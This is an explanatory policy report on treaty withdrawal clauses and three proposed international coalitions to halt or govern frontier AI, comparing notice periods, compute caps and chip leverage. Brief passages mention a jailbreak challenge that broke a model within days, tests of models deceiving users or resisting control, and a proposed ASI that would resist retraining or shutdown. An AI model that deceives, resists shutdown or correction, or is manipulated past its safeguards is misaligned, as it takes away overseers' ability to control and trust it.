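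### Arms treaties that members left

Arms treaties usually end with a formal notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the withdrawal terms of several arms and environmental treaties for ideas an AI agreement could borrow. Any member of the Washington Naval Treaty could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without a reason, but the treaty had to run until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the first possible date, after about 14 years. Opponents of the treaty's 5:3 ratio had by then taken control of the Japanese navy, and its designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty's limit was 35,000. The other navies also used the notice period to prepare. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

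The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on further nuclear cuts that had never come into force.

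The United States said it left the INF Treaty in August 2019 because Russia had deployed a missile with a banned range. American officials also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kinds it banned. The 1987 treaty had covered the two countries that mattered at the time, but by 2019 China mattered too. According to Scher and colleagues, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

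New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

A state that stays out of a treaty can also lead members to leave it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. All five feared Russia, which had never joined.

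### What a withdrawal clause does

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Most governments insist on an exit clause. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) found that the typical treaty in a random sample has an end date and lets members withdraw. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knows of no treaty that expressly forbids withdrawal.

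An exit clause may help a treaty attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes it as insurance, since joining is less risky for a state that can leave if others quit or circumstances change. A long notice period protects the remaining members from a sudden exit. Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed the notice periods of 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. According to Helfer, Koremenos later found that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when their members have trouble making each other comply. Members of an AI halt would find this extremely difficult.

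| Agreement | Notice | Members that have given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea, twice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
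| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | – |
| MIRI draft agreement | 12 months | – |

Most of the arms treaties let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other members can dispute its reasons but have no procedure for overruling its decision.

North Korea tested how far this freedom goes. It gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed only one more day, because the rest of the three-month notice period had passed in 1993. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect. If the 1993 suspension counted as a revocation, North Korea had to give a full new notice in 2003. Many governments also rejected its stated reasons, American hostility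 and a resolution by the IAEA's board. Finke reports that the United States still treats the withdrawal as a violation of the treaty. The parties never settled whether North Korea is still a member, but this made little practical difference because the Security Council used its own powers to impose sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test.

A notice period can also give a country time to change its mind. South Africa announced in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A court there ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice in March 2017, before the withdrawal took effect. Requiring legislative approval in the United States or China would make a hasty exit from an AI agreement harder. But President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking Congress, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to stop its government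 from leaving an agreement.

### Finke's search for an end point

An AI halt is supposed to end when AI becomes safe to develop. Finke found that none of the treaties he reviewed sets out conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate what happens when a member wants to leave early.

Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps training compute, and looks for a condition that would allow them to raise the cap. In order of importance, he thinks the condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks have fallen; leave members enough sovereignty that they would rather stay than cheat; be verifiable; and preferably have worked in an earlier treaty. The first two columns below give his ratings, and the last gives an objection he raises.

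| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers who expect the cap to lapse will prepare for a rush |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause incidents |
| One global AI project | Medium | High | It needs unusually close cooperation and could rival states in power |
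| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how much progress is enough |

The most accurate condition for raising the cap is therefore the hardest to write down. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers. No tester succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people broke the system within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its condition, members would have raised the cap too early.

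Finke proposes imposing the cap now and agreeing on the conditions later, an approach he adapts from the ozone treaties. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed its members mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. Finke would start with the restrictions because AI moves much faster than ozone loss. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

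If the members disagreed, a government that wanted to resume development would only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran handled a similar problem better, because its snapback procedure restored sanctions if there was a deadlock. An AI agreement could likewise keep its cap in place until members agreed to raise it, although some governments might then refuse to join.

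Finke recommends four months' notice for early withdrawal. This is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outside state that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four. Only 28% of the agreements in Koremenos and Nau's survey have notice periods that short. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

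This reasoning doesn't cover an exit by the United States or China, which already have the data centres. If either gave four months' notice and obeyed the cap until the last day, the other could start training that same day. The length of the notice period would then matter less than whether inspectors could stay until it ended. A longer period would still give the other members more time to offer concessions or threaten penalties.

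### The MIRI draft's conditions

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the halt once researchers had a record of solving problems over several years in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work on ASI, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but think it might be too short.

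These conditions are closer to the purpose of the halt than a date is, but they would be very hard to meet. Researchers could study existing models, which the draft lets people keep using, but they could not build a much more capable one to see whether their methods still worked. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. The experts would therefore have to agree based on theory and tests of weaker systems. Some might never be satisfied, and a government that benefited from the halt could always find one to argue for keeping it.

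Under the draft agreement, members would hold a review conference every three years, but in the Executive Council the United States and China could each block any change to the main text. If one of them blocked a change that would loosen the agreement, the other's only lawful alternative would be to leave.

A member that leaves has to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. This timing makes sense because a treaty generally stops binding a state once its withdrawal takes effect. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the exit terms they found in earlier treaties. Members could still take Protective Actions, including military ones, against a former member that tried to build ASI.

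A small country that wanted to leave the agreement might hand its data centres to the council, but it is very hard to imagine the United States or China doing so when the other sits on that council. Scher and colleagues mention some stronger arrangements. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or both could keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Both would have to set these up before either wanted to leave, and both would worry about a rival disabling their computers in a crisis.

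### How quickly the limits would go out of date

Japan had to build new battleships to exceed the naval limits. A developer with better algorithms could defeat the purpose of an AI limit while obeying its text. Suppose that a certain capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the most the MIRI draft allows, and that the compute needed falls by a factor r each year. After t years it takes 10²⁴/rᵗ. This reaches 10²², the level below which the draft requires no approval or monitoring, when rᵗ = 100, so

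t = log 100 / log r.

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, far above the ban's threshold, would come within the permitted 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² could take from 2.5 to 7.9 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual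 models directly and found falls of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it had little data and describes the method as quite unreliable.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years |
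| Tenfold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.0 years |
| Sixtyfold | High end in *The Closing Window* | 1.1 years |

Algorithmic progress might slow by itself under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If much of the progress depended on developers using more compute every year, small runs would have gained less than the averages suggest. The argument rests partly on extrapolation, so a coalition could not safely rely on it.

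Members could respond by lowering the thresholds. The draft's technical body would test newly trained models to see whether this was necessary. But each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor consumer machines.

They therefore rely on the draft's research ban to slow the progress itself. Governments would first restrict funding and publication, expecting most researchers to want legal work and move to something else. This approach has partial precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed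 to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA.

To prevent the compute required from falling from 10²⁴ to 10²² within 20 years, a ban would have to hold the yearly reduction to about 21%, compared with 67% at the threefold rate. A single discovery could account for much of that hundredfold fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, more than eight years of progress at the slower rate. Discoveries are also almost impossible to reverse once known. *The Closing Window* adds that a ban aimed at human researchers would do much less if AI systems could carry out the research, so governments would need to act before developers build such systems.

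### A threat that never visibly arrives

If a halt worked, nobody would build ASI, and members would see every year what they were giving up but not the disaster they were preventing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that ASI would be catastrophic. Twenty years without a disaster under a halt should leave that estimate at 10%, because none would have happened whether or not ASI was dangerous. Voters and new leaders may well take those years as evidence that the risk is lower. The halt would also prevent developers from building more capable models whose behaviour might have convinced doubters of the danger.

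The ozone treaties had the advantage that scientists could measure the hole over Antarctica every year, so governments could see that the danger was real while they were reducing it. Tests of existing AI models could provide some similar evidence, especially if they showed models deceiving their users or resisting control. Finke also suggests watching for incidents, but he considers their absence only weak evidence of safety, since the systems in use during a halt would be less capable than the ones members feared.

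NATO has lasted 35 years beyond the collapse of the Soviet Union, the threat it was formed to counter. Members can leave with a year's notice, but none has. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the alliance already had headquarters, shared bases and officers who had worked together for decades, and many members still wanted American protection. An AI coalition could build similar ties by supplying chips and protection that members would lose if they left. These ties would do less to keep the United States and China in the coalition, because those two countries would be supplying most of the chips and protection.

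The United States and China would probably have to rely on fear of each other. An American president who thought ASI was safe might still keep the halt because China would resume development as soon as the United States did, just as Russia dropped START II after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. This does not require every new leader to believe in the danger, but it works only while neither government expects to win the race that would follow and each can tell whether the other has already started. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly violating it. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a secret AI programme will need fewer chips each year, and a government may have less reason to give notice before it breaks its promise.

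## Three coalitions proposed for AI, compared

Detailed proposals exist for starting an AI coalition with the two leading powers, with countries that want to restrain both of them, or with the United States and its allies. All three would use control of chips to make states follow common rules, but they differ on who should write the rules and whether anyone should develop more powerful AI in the meantime.

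| | US–China coalition | Middle-power coalition | American-led bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The United States and China | States other than those two | The United States and its allies |
| Main leverage | Most of the world's AI computing capacity | Trade and chipmaking | The supply of advanced chips |
| How it decides | Both must agree | Members follow penalties set in advance | The United States leads and consults |
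| Closest precedent | The superpowers' joint drafting of the NPT | The Montreal Protocol's trade bans | CoCom |

### The United States and China in charge

MIRI likens its proposed agreement to a wartime coalition between rivals, but the agreement's institutions would be much more formal. The Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would set policy and the budget. It would also appoint the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once. The technical body would track chips, check how data centres use them and keep the list of approved training methods. Either council member could veto its decisions.

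A council that needs unanimity could be slow to react if researchers found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. The Director-General could therefore tighten a limit immediately when delay would be risky. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either government could undo an emergency limit by doing nothing. It would be safer to extend the limit automatically unless both governments objected.

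Other members would have little say. The council could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. In return, they would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the council's members would fund.

Scher and colleagues compare the council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 governments and no vetoes. The drafting of the NPT is a closer match. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then bargained for changes and won a binding promise of disarmament talks. Scher and colleagues expect similar negotiations over who sits on the council and leave room for states with special leverage over AI, though each new member would bring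 another veto.

Taiwan would need a separate arrangement. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which Taiwan considers itself bound by the NPT and admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement that includes the United States. They say Taiwan never signed the treaty, but the government in Taipei ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the UN.

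The nuclear arrangement shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan while its legal status remains unsettled. However, the inspections did not stop Taiwan from pursuing a secret weapons programme, which continued until an informant exposed it. An AI agreement would also require a larger concession from Taipei, because Beijing would gain a veto over the rules for Taiwan's most important industry.

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical six-stage path to the full agreement, which they do not present as a recommendation.

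| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two leaders promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals |
| 2 | They exchange confidential yearly reports, including data-centre locations, and announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect |
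| 5 | Researchers and governments work on the problems that make ASI dangerous |
| 6 | The world develops ASI safely |

Starting with less demanding steps makes sense when neither government will accept a halt. But the second stage would reveal data-centre locations before anyone had agreed to a limit, which was part of the Soviet objection in 1946. This time both sides would disclose their sites, though China might reveal more, since American companies already announce many of their large ones. The incident channel and the oral understanding on military AI that the two governments reached in 2026 belong to the early stages.

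Once the agreement took effect, the coalition would have to find the chips quickly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Bringing the smallest clusters that the draft covers under monitoring could take two years. Starting with the largest clusters would put most of the capacity under monitoring early, because a few large sites hold most of the chips.

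### A coalition of middle powers

The middle-power proposal is for countries that cannot compete in a race to ASI or stop one alone. The usual alternative, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to side with a superpower and hope to remain independent after it becomes dominant. This would not protect a country from an ASI that nobody controlled, so the proposal argues that most middle powers should try to stop every developer, including their own protector's.

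Members would adopt inspection rules like those in the MIRI draft and press non-members to do the same. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider carried out more dangerous research, members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Agreeing on these steps in advance would warn outsiders what to expect and spread any retaliation across the group.

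In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This claim has the same legal weakness as the MIRI draft's Protective Actions, and the military problem is worse. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but none could attack American or Chinese data centres without risking its own destruction.

The table below shows which groups could bring the agreement into force by reaching its two thresholds, 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The figures are rounded 2025 estimates, with GDP at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and population from the United Nations.

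| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
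| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |

The European Union and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves. The rich democracies have more than enough income but less than half the population they need, so without India they would have to recruit several other large countries. A superpower that wanted to delay the agreement could concentrate on keeping India out.

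These thresholds do not measure how much power the group would have over AI. The Montreal Protocol counted its members' share of the chemicals it restricted. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but not the main Taiwanese and South Korean chip factories or Japan's equipment makers. The light sources for ASML's machines come from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by blocking their export. A required share of chipmaking would better test whether the coalition was ready to act.

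One reader objected that sharing the cost of retaliation would not stop the United States from pressuring members one at a time. One of the proposal's authors agreed that this was a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. If, for illustration, a country gained 10 units by staying in the coalition and the United States threatened it with a loss of 30 for doing so, the other members would have to threaten it with a loss of more than 20 for leaving. Carrying out that threat would also hurt them.

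Britain faced comparable coalitions when it was the leading naval power. In 1780 Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to protect their neutral trade from the British navy. When the Dutch decided to join, Britain declared war on them before they could claim the league's protection. Russia, Denmark, Sweden and Prussia formed a second league in 1800. Britain attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen the next April. The Russian tsar who had led the league was already dead, and the league soon collapsed.

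The author's more basic answer was that the coalition would need governments that truly feared ASI. A government that expected ASI to end its independence even in the best case would be much harder to buy off than one that joined for lesser reasons. This is plausible, but it means that the penalties cannot be a major reason for the founding members to join.

The same reader doubted that economic pressure could stop a superpower that thought it was two to five years from ASI and expected a decisive advantage. The author replied that harsh measures might at least slow its programme while the middle powers prepared a stronger military deterrent. The proposal acknowledges that even total isolation may not be enough by then, so it depends heavily on governments acting early.

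Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives middle powers almost the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop ASI and warns that the United States might then have 99% of world GDP. It argues that middle powers should help the United States beat China and insist on access to the best American models in return. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres and investing in AI companies. Forethought says they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States refuses.

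The United States might still break such a deal with a middle power once it had ASI. Forethought suggests that allies could demand switches to disable American data centres if they lost access, or ask the United States to build an ASI that would refuse to attack them. But it concedes that, to be binding, this refusal would have to survive any American attempt to retrain the ASI or turn it off, which Americans might reasonably consider insane. Asking for such an ASI would also be useless if nobody knew how to give one a chosen goal.

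Forethought lists a pause among middle powers' possible demands, but only as a stopgap, and notes that pausing would give up a great deal if AI is easy to control. This is the main disagreement between the two plans. A share in ASI could be extremely valuable if the ASI can be controlled, but would be worthless otherwise. Governments would also have trouble following both plans, because they cannot supply the United States with chips in exchange for access while withholding chips to stop the race.

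### An American-led bloc

Belfield wrote his plan in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. It begins with national rules for the largest training runs. Governments would make these rules consistent through an International AI Agency, which he expects to grow out of cooperation among the government institutes that test AI models. He thinks China would probably stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

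Under the Secure Chips Agreement, only states that passed the agency's checks could buy advanced chips in large numbers. Members would first create a registry of chips, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would later check samples of the chips. The time future chips took to answer a coded signal could help show where they were. These chips could also slow down or stop working if they did not receive regular approval.

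Belfield models the agreement on the NPT, but under the NPT the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to restrain others. Without China, the agreement would look more like CoCom. It would be less rigid than CoCom in one way, since a state that accepted the agency's rules could regain access to chips. Belfield thinks this could eventually give China a way out of the present controls.

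He also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and received different levels of access. He expects the United States to be the main decision-maker in the AI project too, because it would not want its allies to outvote it. The allies could object or leave. The leader can also remove a partner, as the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system.

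The case for such a project depends on democracies having a clear lead. Belfield argues that if no rival were close behind, the project could spend longer on security and testing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly and slow its adversaries, then share the benefits with countries that joined.

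If a rival is six months behind and keeps going, the leader can spend at most six months on safety before the rival catches up. That time is useful if the remaining safety problems are small, but Scher and colleagues think solving them could take decades. Trying to widen the lead could also be dangerous. People who argue for an American race usually assume that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*. Rivals who believe this have the motive for sabotage that MAIM describes. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would also make it more likely that developers lose control of ASI and that liberal democracy suffers.

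Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten rivals less than a purely American one, because Washington would find it hard to secretly persuade its allies to support a surprise attack, and because the project could show rivals some of its safety tests. But he would put the data centres in the United States, under American guard, with Washington making the decisions. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt that the allies could stop an American president.

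The bloc would also restrain other countries more than the United States. Its main penalty is the loss of advanced chips, which American companies design. If the agency found an American developer breaking the rules, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory withhold what they supply, but they would be punishing the country that leads the agreement and helps protect them. The joint project would meanwhile keep advancing towards AI that matches people at most tasks. Belfield thinks a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, 100,000 times the MIRI draft's limit, could be possible by 2030.

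### Who has the computers and who makes the chips

Epoch AI's incomplete 2025 count put about 75% of AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

| Coalition | Share of identified computing capacity | Position in chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | About 90% | Leads in chip design but needs Taiwanese factories and foreign equipment |
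| All middle powers | At most 10% | Has the most advanced factories and the machines that print the finest circuits |
| United States and its allies | 75% to 85% | Controls nearly every advanced step |

The United States and China could halt most frontier training by ordering companies on their own territory to stop. They would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan mainly to prevent anyone else from building a rival supply chain. The middle powers could restrict new chips but could not switch off those that American companies already had, so a superpower that expected to reach ASI soon might get there with its existing chips.

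The gap in spending makes it unlikely that middle powers could build a comparable stock of their own. The Brookings Institution reports that private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Five large American technology companies expected capital spending of over $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

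Belfield suggests that if Washington excluded US allies from its project, they might combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers and cheap Scandinavian electricity. He cites reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, or at most €20 billion a year. He doubts that the East Asian allies would risk their American protection for such a project, but thinks the possibility would give them some bargaining power. The middle-power coalition would need the same countries to take an even larger risk, because it would be trying to stop the American project.

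### Whose power would grow

The MIRI draft would give the United States and China authority inside every other member. A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to train a medical model with more than 10²² FLOP would normally need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body could exempt medical work, but either government could veto the exemption. An inspector could therefore use safety as a pretext to block a foreign competitor.

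Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised data centres and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of ASI. This is a good reason to prefer their draft to an uncontrolled race, but it does not show that two governments should have all the votes. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Control by several countries would mean little to the other members unless some of them sat on the council.

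Belfield accepts that critics could attack his agreement, like the NPT, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He thinks large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. The division would be sharper if chips needed regular approval to keep working, because whoever gave the approval could disable another country's AI by withholding it. Spreading that authority among several members would reduce the danger, but the United States would probably resist giving others a veto over its own chips.

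The middle-power coalition would spread authority more widely at first. Forethought sees advantages in more independent powers, because if one country's political system failed, the others would not all fail with it. It also warns that more powers could mean more wars and more racing. If the coalition succeeded, the United States and China would eventually have to join, and they would probably demand the same vetoes that the MIRI draft gives them.

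### What governments support at the end of 2026

Of the three proposed coalitions, governments have done the most to build an American-led bloc. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, according to Brookings. The European Union joined it in June 2026. November's declaration against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, which India signed, serves a similar purpose. These agreements protect the bloc's supply of chips but don't include Belfield's proposal to make access to chips depend on safety rules. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes an international agency with the power to impose that condition unlikely while he is president.

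China is building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July to establish it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among the founders. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step. That could be harder if separate American and Chinese groups treated each other as competitors.

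Neither the middle-power proposal nor the MIRI draft has a known government sponsor. The EU, India and Brazil, which could help the middle-power proposal reach its thresholds, have each joined a group led by the United States or China. Membership may not prevent them from joining another coalition, but it gives Washington or Beijing one more benefit to withdraw if they do.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has banned ASI. The American ban that Yassamin Ansari has called for would be hard to enact, because a bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a more limited bill in September 2025, which would require developers to put their most advanced models through federal testing before release. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians have backed a campaign by the advocacy group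 ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a bill it opposes rarely becomes law.

A British ban could still matter because Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is a British company. But its American parent could move the forbidden work to California unless the United States had passed a similar law.
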